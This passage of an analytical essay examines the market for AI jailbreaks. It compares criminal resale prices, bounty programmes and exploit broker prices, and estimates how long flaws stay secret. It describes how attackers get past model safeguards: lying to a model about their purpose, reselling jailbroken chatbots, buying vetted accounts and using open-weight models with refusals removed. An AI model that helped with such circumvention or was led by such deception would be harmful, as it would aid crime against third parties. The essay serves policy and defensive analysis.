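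The creators in this case are the closest known equivalent to people who find exploits and supply them to a reseller. Microsoft hasn't said whether the providers paid them, or how much. The product also went to many users, so it wasn't an exclusive secret.

Many buyers of stolen access may not want a jailbreak. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) found resellers offering access at 70% to 90% below the official price. One reseller had nearly 900 active users and got its supply by exploiting free credits for Amazon's cloud service. Some customers just want a discount, and Kirk thinks others are probably in China, where the leading American models aren't available. Surveys that count all these sales as "criminal AI" therefore exaggerate the demand for forbidden answers.

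The accounts most relevant to jailbreaking are the less restricted ones that developers reserve for vetted security professionals. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a seller who advertised such accounts in 2026 for $140, then raised the price to $600, citing high demand. Another forum user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest couldn't verify either claim.

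If the prices are real, a vetted account costs up to 20 times as much as a set of jailbreak instructions. The higher price makes sense because the account should work more reliably and attract less suspicion. It also means that the vetting programmes have created something worth stealing. A criminal who can buy one of these accounts has little reason to pay more than about $600 for a jailbreak that allows the same tasks, at least until the developer notices and closes the account.

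| Offer | Advertised price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Key to an ordinary Claude account | $4 | Maor |
| Jailbreak instructions | About $30 | Group-IB |
| Grok resold with a jailbreak | $12.99–99 a month | ThreatDown |
| WormGPT-style chatbot | €60–100 a month | The Record |
| Account for vetted defenders | $140–600 | ReliaQuest |
| Private installation of an unrestricted chatbot | €5,000 | The Record |

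### Exploit brokers run a different kind of business

Most of the sellers in the table want as many customers as possible, while an exploit broker wants only a few. A seller charging $30 would need about 43,000 sales to make the $1.3 million that Peter Williams received for eight exploit components.

Selling to thousands of people also makes secrecy almost impossible, since any of them could be a researcher or work for the developer. ThreatDown's researchers got the Grok reseller's chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions just by asking. A Cato researcher told The Record that xAI could in theory search for such instructions and cut off the accounts that send them, though sellers would then try something else. A service like this can survive only if the developer isn't looking very hard or the seller can find new jailbreaks cheaply. Either way, there would be little reason to pay much for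 a jailbreak.

Customers seem to be paying for convenience. They get a working chatbot, the option to pay in cryptocurrency and sometimes technical support, without having to keep up with which jailbreaks still work. This is closer to the trade in ready-made phishing kits than to the trade in zero-days.

Some jailbreaks may be worth more than these low prices suggest. People with better jailbreaks may keep them or sell them privately, leaving mostly weaker ones on the public market, just as the attacks that developers see may be the weaker ones.

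### Capable attackers have managed without a supplier

If anyone were paying high prices for jailbreaks, it would probably be state-backed hackers or large criminal groups. In publicly known cases, such attackers mostly got past the safeguards themselves or chose a model that didn't need jailbreaking.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the most prominent case, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including government agencies and financial institutions. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The attackers got Claude to do this by lying about who they were and what the work was for. That takes some skill, but a group able to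 run such a campaign has people who can do it.

Ciancaglini and Sancho see the campaign as a sign that sophisticated attackers want unrestricted models, but they warn against assuming that ordinary criminals need them too. They may be right about the demand, but attackers who want an unrestricted model won't necessarily pay someone else to unlock it.

People with less money have also used jailbroken models. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a lone Russian-speaking operator who used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini from September 2025. The model wrote posts for his Telegram channel, which was aimed at Trump supporters and had about 17,000 subscribers. It also helped him run a cryptocurrency fraud and managed the stolen keys he used to access AI services.

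Whether an attacker should make a jailbreak or buy one depends on how long it takes to make. In December 2025 Xander Davies of AISI reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team needed about 10 minutes to get past a model's safeguards for most harmful requests and about 5 hours for biological misuse. The best-defended model took around 7 hours. If an expert's time is worth $200 an hour (an invented figure), the costs are

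10 minutes × $200 an hour = $33

5 hours × $200 an hour = $1,000

7 hours × $200 an hour = $1,400

An attacker who employs such an expert shouldn't pay more than this for a jailbreak. A jailbreak would have to save the expert 225 hours, or nearly six weeks of work, to be worth the $45,000 that Hacking Team paid for a Flash exploit. Most criminals would take longer than AISI's testers, who are unusually skilled, and newer models may be harder to break. Developers also close accounts during the search, although using stolen keys reduces the cost of losing them. Still, safeguards would have to become many times harder to break before a skilled attacker had reason to pay exploit prices.

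Other attackers use models with weaker safeguards. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used a model on the public site Hugging Face to write its commands. Ciancaglini and Sancho recount that the team attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group it links to Russia. Trim recommended several other models for when Claude refused, including an open-weight one with its refusals removed.

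Researchers disagree about how far this shift has gone. Check Point Research found in early 2026 that criminals liked the idea of running their own models but were often disappointed by the results. One seller of hacking tools called it "more of a burden than something productive" and still preferred commercial models. Later in the year, ReliaQuest saw criminals moving towards open-weight models without refusals, because these are predictable and private and nobody can close the user's account. Open-weight models improved during those months, which may explain the difference, but the two companies may also have been studying different people.

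ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose publishers advertised them as having no guardrails. Users downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. The company didn't test whether the models actually lacked guardrails, and one person can account for many downloads. Many of the users probably have harmless reasons, such as writing fiction. But a criminal who is satisfied with one of these models doesn't need to buy a jailbreak, so free models limit how much jailbreak sellers can charge.

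### Researchers would probably miss a private market

None of these studies identifies an exploit broker that buys jailbreaks. ReliaQuest mentions "AI access brokers", but these sell accounts to anyone who answers an advertisement.

This is weak evidence that no such broker exists. Security companies watch forums and Telegram channels, but governments' exploit suppliers have often dealt only with people they knew. Hacking Team's purchases became public because somebody leaked its e-mails, and Williams's sales became public because prosecutors charged him. A trade in jailbreaks could now be where the exploit trade was before brokers published their prices.

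The value of the missing evidence depends on how likely researchers would have been to find a private market if there were one. Suppose that someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that exploit brokers buy jailbreaks, and that forum research would have had a 10% chance of revealing it. After learning that the researchers found nothing, the person should think the chance is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 28%

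So the lack of reports barely changes the estimate. If the research had an 80% chance of finding such a trade, the same lack of reports would cut the estimate to 8%.

The lower figure for detection is more realistic. Check Point Research warns that the most capable actors it studies leave far fewer traces on open forums than the rest. It learned this from VoidLink, a sophisticated piece of malware that one developer built in under a week with a commercial AI coding tool. The malware looked like months of work by a team, and the researchers learned how it was made only because the developer accidentally exposed the planning files. Sophos' *AI in the underground* also notes that some criminals may be experimenting without joining forum discussions.

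A buyer might also hire people to find jailbreaks instead of buying the jailbreaks themselves. Sophos has seen more advertisements since January 2026 for specialists who can help criminals use AI, including prompt engineers. A government contractor could legally hire people to find jailbreaks, just as Trenchant employed people to build exploits. The jailbreaks would then stay secret, and there would be no sale for researchers to find.

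### What would settle the question

The simplest evidence would be an exploit broker's public price list with an entry for jailbreaks. Several brokers already advertise for exploits, so one that wanted jailbreaks from strangers might well advertise for them too. An offer would show only that a broker was interested. A contract or payment record, from a leak or a prosecution, would show what the broker had paid and whether it had demanded exclusive rights. In the Storm-2139 case, payment records would show whether the providers paid the creators to make the bypass tools.

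Researchers could study the public market by repeating Lin and colleagues' test purchases with current models. A hundred sets of instructions at $30 each would cost $3,000. The researchers could measure how many sellers deliver, how many of the jailbreaks work, and how many are copies of free ones. If the paid jailbreaks worked no better than the free ones, customers would be paying mainly for convenience or being defrauded.

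Only developers can look for the private market directly. If an unpublished jailbreak appears in requests from hundreds of accounts, a retail service is probably behind it. If it appears only in the accounts of a few skilled, unconnected attackers, they may share a supplier. Attackers can hide a shared jailbreak by rewording it, and two groups may find the same one independently. But a developer that kept seeing unrelated hacking groups use the same unpublished jailbreaks would have good evidence of a trade like the one in exploits.

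## How far bounties fall short of what a finding is worth to attackers

The highest public offer for a jailbreak comes from a developer. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that makes its models answer dangerous questions about biology, far more than any price researchers have seen for a jailbreak on criminal forums. But most jailbreaks earn no bounty, and developers choose who may compete for the largest rewards. So whether a bounty falls short depends on what the finding is and who has it.

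### Developers pay for a few kinds of finding

When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it offered up to $20,000 for security flaws and nothing for problems with its models' behaviour. It said the behaviour problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that many bounty programmes excluded jailbreaks, and that people in the industry accepted that every model in use could be jailbroken to some extent. A developer that paid for every jailbreak could therefore spend a lot just to confirm that its models can be jailbroken.

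Both companies settled on paying mainly for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) offered up to $15,000 for one that worked in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer a set number of harmful questions. Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 that May, for weapons-related jailbreaks only. The maximum later reached $35,000, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a newer version of the company's safeguards. Anthropic also started paying less for narrower jailbreaks and multiplying the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer that had at least 75% of the detail of an unguarded model's. A criminal buyer would also care about how many questions a jailbreak works on and how detailed the answers are, since one that makes the answers much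 worse is worth little.

OpenAI kept its top reward at $25,000 for a year. Its *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered that amount for a single prompt that answered ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that answered them using several prompts. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated those amounts a month later. By April 2026, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a prompt to answer only five questions, but without setting off the model's moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

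| Programme | Date of terms | Top reward | Known payouts | Open to | Excluded or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | July 2026 | $50,000 | Unknown | Approved applicants, under NDA | Partial successes earn only discretionary awards |
| OpenAI, safety | March 2026 | Not in the launch announcement | $250 on average over three months | Anyone | Jailbreaks; agent hijacks that work less than half the time |
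| OpenAI, security | November 2026 | $172,000 with bonuses | 209 awards by March 2025 | Anyone | Testing the company's forum |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | January 2026 | $35,000 | $55,000 in total in a 2025 contest | Approved applicants, under NDA | Narrower jailbreaks earn less |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | July 2026 | None announced | Unknown | Security researchers | Other kinds of jailbreak |
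| Google, AI flaws | Mid-2026 | $20,000 | Unknown | Anyone | Jailbreaks |

Anthropic has not promised to pay for jailbreaks that help with hacking, even though these have the most obvious commercial value. Criminals can make money from hacking much more easily than from biology. Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks to the cyber programme it opened after the Fable 5 shutdown, but its description of the programme mentions no payment. Its ordinary security bounty doesn't cover them either. Under the rules Anthropic published in May, jailbreaks are out of scope and finders should e-mail them instead.

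Other developers' bounties cover even fewer kinds of finding. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security issues, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had no bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google's programme covers attacks that make its AI products leak private data or take harmful actions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. None of the programmes in the table advertises a reward for a dangerous-capability finding. The post suggests that independent organisations could offer one, for example to whoever first shows in a controlled setting that a model can copy itself and survive without help.

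### Most participants earn little

The maximum bounty is also a poor guide to what a typical finder earns. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public contest in which 339 people tried to get past an early version of its classifiers, in more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, and only one had a fully universal jailbreak. The prize money averaged $162 per participant.

OpenAI's safety bounty has paid very little. It covers prompt injections that hijack an AI agent and several other kinds of misuse, but a hijack must work at least half the time to qualify (OpenAI, 2026). The forum post reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six findings in the programme's history. The average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. By contrast, the company's security bounty rewarded 209 submissions in its first two years, about nine a month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI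 Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*.

The post dates the safety programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so the six awards may cover nearly a year or only a few months. They also don't prove that OpenAI is stingy, since its products may already be fairly robust. The post calls this the most likely explanation, but notes that outsiders can't check it because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why.

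### A $6,500 award for reaching OpenAI's code

In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a security company, broke into OpenAI's online forum and used it to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. They combined a flaw in the forum's image-processing software with a weakness in OpenAI's sign-in system. One account was connected to OpenAI's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) reports that the researchers proved this by proposing a harmless change to the code, then stopped. The work took under 72 hours from the first discovery, and the team spent less than $3,000 on AI models, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026).

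OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. It paid $6,500 on 1 September, when its advertised maximum was $100,000. After the AI costs, the three researchers had at least $3,500 left between them.

OpenAI disputes that $6,500 was its price for a way into its code. The award was for the weakness on OpenAI's side, not for the actions against Discourse, which makes the forum software and hosts the forum on its own servers. OpenAI said it had explicitly excluded testing on those servers from its bounty. Such a rule makes sense because OpenAI can't freely give strangers permission to attack another company's servers.

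But an attacker would have ignored the rule. The complete attack was potentially worth far more than either half, because employees could have connected e-mail, Slack and other services to their accounts. A foreign intelligence agency would probably have paid well over $6,500 for it. The researchers also took a legal risk by going through an excluded system, since a bounty program normally protects only testing that its rules allow.

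OpenAI raised its rewards two months later. Critical flaws in its main products now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones up to $100,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Hacktron's award would be $26,000 if quadrupled, but it was too old for a top-up, which OpenAI gave only to awards from the previous 30 days.

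Reporting also brought Hacktron publicity and access. In November OpenAI announced that it would work with the company to test its connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). For a security company, that may easily be worth more than the bounty. A lone finder who can't turn a famous report into customers would have had much less reason to accept $6,500.

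### What an attacker might pay for a universal jailbreak

No sale price for a universal jailbreak is public. Retail sellers mostly charge for a jailbroken chatbot and keep the method secret, and a private buyer who announced a purchase would alert the developer. The price can therefore only be estimated indirectly. A sensible buyer would pay no more than the lowest of three amounts: the extra profit the jailbreak would bring in, the cost of making another one, and the price of a substitute.

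**Profit.** Nobody has published figures on what a jailbreak adds to a criminal's income, but we can estimate how much it would have to add to be worth more than $50,000. Suppose free models catch up with the jailbroken one after 6.5 months, as in the earlier example. A jailbreak with a half-life of 3 months would then give its owner about 3.4 months of use on average, and one with a half-life of 12 months about 5.4. After the costs of access, the first would have to add roughly $14,900 a month and the second $9,200. A serious ransomware group might manage that, but most customers of a $60-a-month chatbot surely couldn't.

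The earlier estimate of $1,000 to $1,400 for making another jailbreak may already be out of date. The summary of *State of Jailbreaks* mentions models whose jailbreaking time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, a 42-fold increase. Another increase of that size would bring the time to 294 hours, or $58,800 at the same invented wage of $200 an hour, and a buyer might then prefer to pay OpenAI's price.

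*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a more recent estimate, from August. It models an attacker who tries many candidate jailbreaks on a few requests each, drops those that fail, and tests the rest on about a hundred more requests. A candidate counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a field. For some combinations of model and field, no candidate passed, and the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak is at least $14,200, with 95% confidence.

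A test that finds nothing can still suggest the minimum effort an attacker would need. If a tester tries 300 candidate jailbreaks and none is universal, the share that are universal is probably below 1%, because if it were higher, the tester would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. An attacker drawing on the same pool would therefore need at least 100 tries on average. But attackers may draw on a different pool. A skilled one who invents a new kind of jailbreak may succeed much sooner, and one who copies old ones may never succeed.

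**Substitutes.** Where a free model isn't good enough, a criminal might buy accounts meant for vetted defenders, which are advertised at $140 to $600 each. If the developer closed each account after a month (an invented figure), 6.5 months of access would cost about $900 to $3,900.

| Method | Most a buyer should pay | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit, one model only | $61,000–98,000 | Invented profits; half-life of 3 or 12 months |
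| Extra profit, jailbreak carries over to new models | $78,000–312,000 | The same |
| Making another by hand | $1,000–1,400 | Hours measured in 2025; invented wage |
| Making another by searching, best-defended cases | At least $14,200 | Modelled attacker, August 2026 |
| Replacement accounts for 6.5 months | $900–3,900 | Advertised prices; invented account life |

These rough figures suggest that the largest jailbreak bounties exceed what many buyers would pay. A criminal who can hire an expert or buy a vetted account has little reason to pay $35,000. The profit figures apply only to a buyer who can do neither and can't make do with a free model.

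Fable 5 may be an exception. At the end of June Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it and that its classifiers made jailbreaks very costly to produce. If that is still true, attackers could not cheaply make another jailbreak or buy a weaker model instead, and the profit estimates would be the relevant measure of what a jailbreak is worth to them. Even the lowest of those estimates looks large when the bounty programme advertises no reward.

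A biology jailbreak has to be judged differently, because very few people could make money from one. A terrorist group that wanted it might have little to spend, so the jailbreak's market price could be close to zero even if the possible harm were enormous. OpenAI's $50,000 bounty is probably enough to outbid such a buyer, but it may be too low to persuade enough skilled people to search.

### The gap is probably larger for hijacked agents

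Exploit prices are a better guide for prompt injections. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense was reportedly offering $3 million to $5 million for zero-days in WhatsApp or iMessage, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which stresses that such sums pay for "exclusive, working capability".

Hijacking an agent that reads its owner's mail could expose equally private messages, but the attack would probably be worth much less, because it may work only some of the time and the developer can change a hosted product overnight. Even at 1% of Crowdfense's lower figure, the price would be $30,000. Google's highest reward for an AI flaw is $20,000, and the average for OpenAI's safety bounty, according to the forum post, is $250.

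This comparison may be unfair to OpenAI, because its small awards may have gone to small problems. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes, so a hijack that exposed many users' data might also qualify for the security bounty, which pays far more. But the finder can't count on the larger payment when deciding whether to report.

### A secret jailbreak scores lower and sells for more

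Developers could set rewards more consistently if they agreed on which jailbreaks matter most. Anthropic is working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of its scores on four axes.

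| Axis | What raises the severity score | Effect on the market price |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond existing tools | Raises it |
| Breadth | It works for more kinds of attack | Raises it |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes less effort and skill | Raises it, though less for expert buyers |
| Discoverability | Attackers can get hold of it more easily | Lowers it, to nothing once the jailbreak is public |

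Severity and price mostly rise and fall together. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. It would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell, and a buyer would have lost interest for the same reason.

Severity scores and market prices treat discoverability differently. A jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Suppose two jailbreaks score the same on everything else, but one is on a popular forum and the other took its finder three months and is known to nobody else. The forum jailbreak is more severe on this scale, but nobody would pay for it, while the secret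 one might sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since more people can use the public jailbreak today. It would work badly for setting rewards, because a developer that paid by severity level would offer less for the jailbreaks that are hardest to find and easiest to sell, and finders would lower the score of their own reports by keeping quiet. The draft doesn't set any rewards, and its axes could easily support a better rule, in which developers pay for capability gain, breadth and ease of use, then add a premium for a jailbreak that others are unlikely to find.

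The low score is also accurate only if no one but the reporter has the jailbreak. If someone else has found it and is selling it privately, the danger is greater than the score indicates, and the developer has no way of knowing. Anthropic can set a level higher than the calculated one when it thinks the formula underestimates the risk, for example because the jailbreak will take a long time to fix. A slow fix would also raise the jailbreak's market price.

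### Reporting has costs besides low pay

The inequality in the first section treated a bounty as certain money. In practice the developer may not pay, and reporting takes work. If q is the chance of getting the bounty and C is the cost of reporting, the value of a report is

qB + R − C

Suppose a newcomer finds a universal biology jailbreak that might qualify for OpenAI's $50,000. With a 40% chance of getting into the programme and a 50% chance that the report then qualifies, q is 20%. If an application, a write-up and further tests cost $4,000 in time and credit for the discovery is worth $2,000, reporting is worth

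0.2 × $50,000 + $2,000 − $4,000 = $8,000

For a tester already in the programme with an 80% chance of success, the same calculation gives $38,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same bounty can be generous to an insider and a weak incentive for a newcomer. The April 2026 terms also reserved the $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, so anyone who found one later had no guarantee of payment.

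Confidentiality lowers R, the value of the credit. OpenAI's April terms put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under the NDA. Its first security bounty also required secrecy until the company's security team released the details (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*). Keeping a working jailbreak secret protects the public while the developer fixes it. But a researcher who can never describe the discovery can't use it to get a job or to pressure a developer that is slow to act.

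An NDA may also stop a finder from warning other developers whose models have the same weakness. The developer is then buying something close to exclusive rights to the finding, though to fix the problem. Anthropic's security bounty handles this better. Finders must wait for written confirmation from Anthropic before telling anyone about a flaw in its systems, but the company promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. The same promise would be just as useful for jailbreaks.

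A finder can't bargain either. Anthropic's security rules forbid demanding payment as a condition of disclosing a flaw. This protects the company from extortion, but it also means finders must hand over their findings before learning how much they will be paid. Someone selling to an exploit broker negotiates a price first, though the buyer may not honour it.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but this protection is weaker than it looks because Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether the research was in good faith. It also excludes people who live in any country under US sanctions from bounties. On a plain reading, that includes Russia, so a finder living there can't collect one but can sell an exploit to Operation Zero.

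People who look for jailbreaks also risk losing their accounts, because their requests can look exactly like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for AI research in 2024, under which developers would promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. In 2025 they called for standard forms for reporting AI flaws and a shared system for passing reports to every affected developer. Such promises would cost developers little money and help even finders who don't care about bounties. But honest testers are hard to tell from criminals who claim to be testing, which is one reason developers prefer to approve people in advance.

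Rejections are the other common complaint, but screening reports is hard for developers. In July, GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-written reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic's rules let it close theoretical or AI-written reports as "Not Applicable", and require finders to show that an attack works. A small, private programme is easier to run, but it shuts out unknown finders, who might then sell their findings elsewhere. The forum post suggests letting newcomers try out in a test environment, with an AI model doing the first round of grading.

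### A bounty may not have to match the attacker's price

Most people who find a jailbreak would probably never sell it to a criminal at any price. People posted many early jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord for free, and the Hacktron team reported its attack without knowing how much it would be paid. For people like these, a bounty only has to make reporting worth the effort, which can cost far less than outbidding an intelligence agency.

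A bounty can also lower the price attackers will pay for a finding, even if it persuades no seller to report to the developer instead. Suppose each honest searcher has an independent 10% chance of finding and reporting a particular jailbreak within a year. The jailbreak has a 59% chance of staying secret for the year with 5 searchers, but only a 12% chance with 20. A buyer who would pay $100,000 for a jailbreak that was sure to last should offer $59,000 with 5 searchers and $12,000 with 20. Attracting 15 more searchers therefore cuts the seller's price by about 80%, assuming the developer can fix what they report.

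I find this a good argument for modest bounties that are open to many people. It supports the current programmes less well, because they mostly offer their large jailbreak rewards to a small group. The calculation also assumes that different people tend to find the same jailbreak. If there are thousands of different ones, honest searchers will rarely find the one that is for sale. Because a jailbreak is easy to copy, one willing seller can then supply every buyer, even if the other 99 finders are honest.

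Price matters most to the few people who would consider selling. Someone in this group who needs money will compare the $8,000 that a report is realistically worth to them with what a buyer will pay, rather than a developer's maximum bounty with a broker's advertised price. For most jailbreaks, a buyer may not pay much more than $8,000.

### Data that would show the size of the gap

OpenAI may already have useful evidence on whether higher rewards work. It doubled the biology reward on 9 July and kept GPT-5.5 in the programme until 27 July, so for 18 days testers could earn twice as much for jailbreaking the same model. If OpenAI published the number of participants and successful jailbreaks before and after the change, outsiders could see whether the extra $25,000 brought in more findings. A small effect would be hard to detect, because the period was short and testers' attention was split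 with the newer GPT-5.6.

Developers could publish the number of jailbreak reports they receive, the share they pay for, the median payment and the common reasons for rejection. None of this would reveal how a jailbreak works. They could also report how many people they turned away and whether any of them later proved to have a working jailbreak.

The attackers' side is harder to measure. A leaked contract would reveal only one price. Researchers could instead survey experienced jailbreakers anonymously about the offers they have received and the lowest payment they would accept from a developer, a friendly government or an unknown buyer. People may exaggerate, so a better test would use real money. A trusted organisation could ask finders for sealed bids stating how much they would accept to report a universal jailbreak to the model's developer, then pay the lowest bidders whose jailbreaks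 work. If many bids came in below $50,000, current rewards would be high enough for those finders, and developers could concentrate on admitting more people to their bounty programmes.

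## How long a finding stays useful and whether it can be fixed

Someone who saves a jailbreak for a better model risks it no longer working when that model arrives. Under the timing model described earlier, waiting breaks even if the jailbreak's half-life is about three months and is well worth it if the half-life is a year. Two studies from 2017 found that exploits for ordinary software lasted much longer than that, although AI may have changed this since. Researchers have measured how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but apparently not how long one keeps working.

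### Secret exploits lasted almost seven years on average

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. Outsiders almost never see such collections. They found that more than half of the underlying flaws had not become public. To avoid judging only by the exploits that had already failed, Ablon and Bogart used the statistics that medical researchers use when many patients are still alive at the end of a study.

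"Zero Days, Thousands of Nights" estimates that exploits last an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Neither the type of flaw nor the type of software reliably predicted an exploit's lifespan, though the sample may have been too small to show a link.

Some exploits stopped working on the latest version of a product because a programmer had rewritten the code for other reasons, without noticing the flaw. Others will work forever because the maker no longer updates the product.

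Exploits that the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Ablon and Bogart see this as a reason to develop exploits in-house. The sellers may have had other customers, or may have sold their weaker exploits and kept the best.

In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. The average lifetime of 6.9 years suggests a higher rate, with about 13.5% of exploits failing each year if the risk of failure is constant. But the 5.7% is a median, and the rate varied a lot between years. The half-life is about 5 years based on the average lifetime and 12 based on the median rate, so either way the owner of an exploit had plenty of time to wait for a good target.

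Ablon and Bogart give two possible reasons for the low overlap. Flaws may be so common that fixing one leaves attackers with plenty of others, or so hard to find that anyone else is unlikely to find the same one. Either would support a government that wants to keep secret the flaws it knows about. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) is evidence against the first reason, at least for browsers. It analyzed reports about Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox and found that discovering and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find more.

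### Finders who report flaws collide more often

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public records and data from Google instead of a private collection. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it before the fix became public. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, an encryption library.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Share rediscovered |
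|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low because the project kept poor records. Two teams found its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credits only one. The other figures may be low too, since hardly anyone reports a flaw after the fix is out. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within about a month of the first report.

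The two studies differ mainly because they looked at different flaws. The RAND collection contained exploits that skilled people had built for use, and Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public also discovered the flaws that one private group held. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had chosen to report, many of which no broker would want. If one person finds a flaw with a common tool, someone else who runs the same tool is likely to find it too. In some of the Chrome cases, one of the two "parties" that found the flaw was Google's automated testing system.

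Less serious flaws also seem to be rediscovered more often. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that finders had rediscovered 16.9% of its most serious flaws and 28.1% of those one level down. The RAND estimate is therefore probably closer to the true rate for exploits that governments buy. Herr and colleagues disagree that the yearly rate is as low as 6%, and point out that nobody can check RAND's data because it is still secret.

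Neither study could count cases in which two intelligence agencies found the same flaw and both kept it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's measure, which only captures flaws that became public. Secret rediscovery is the worst outcome for everyone who uses the software, but an agency deciding whether to keep a flaw can easily overlook it because its own exploit keeps working.

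Even the highest of these rates leaves time to hoard flaws. If Android flaws had kept being rediscovered at the first month's rate of 13.9%, their half-life would have been 4.6 months, but the rate dropped sharply after that month.

### Cheap AI searches make many flaws harder to keep secret

Both studies predate AI models that can find serious flaws on their own. In April 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, said that "the discovery premium is gone". It cited Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A thousand runs over the code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A scan of the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000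 and found a 16-year-old flaw that automated tests had encountered five million times without recognising it.

More searching should shorten the time a flaw stays secret. If the chance of someone finding a flaw is proportional to the total effort spent looking, then a tenfold increase in effort from AI would cut the half-life of about 5 years in the RAND data to 6 months, and a nineteenfold increase would cut it to 3 months. The extra effort would not shorten the half-life of flaws that AI can't find.

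The Internet Governance Project and Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, disagree mainly about how many flaws are in that second group. Vlcek accepts that a flaw anyone can find by asking a public model stops being exclusive almost immediately. He thinks this makes the remaining flaws more valuable, and notes that the top broker price has risen from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million. He also reports that different AI tools find largely different flaws in the same code, so a flaw that one tool finds may stay hidden from users of the others.

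Vlcek works for AISLE, which sells AI bug-finding, and his article ends by offering a code audit. His company benefits if customers believe ordinary models miss the most important flaws. The price evidence is also weaker than he suggests, because advertised prices were rising long before AI could do this work. His claim that different tools find different flaws is more useful, because outsiders could test it by running several tools on the same code.

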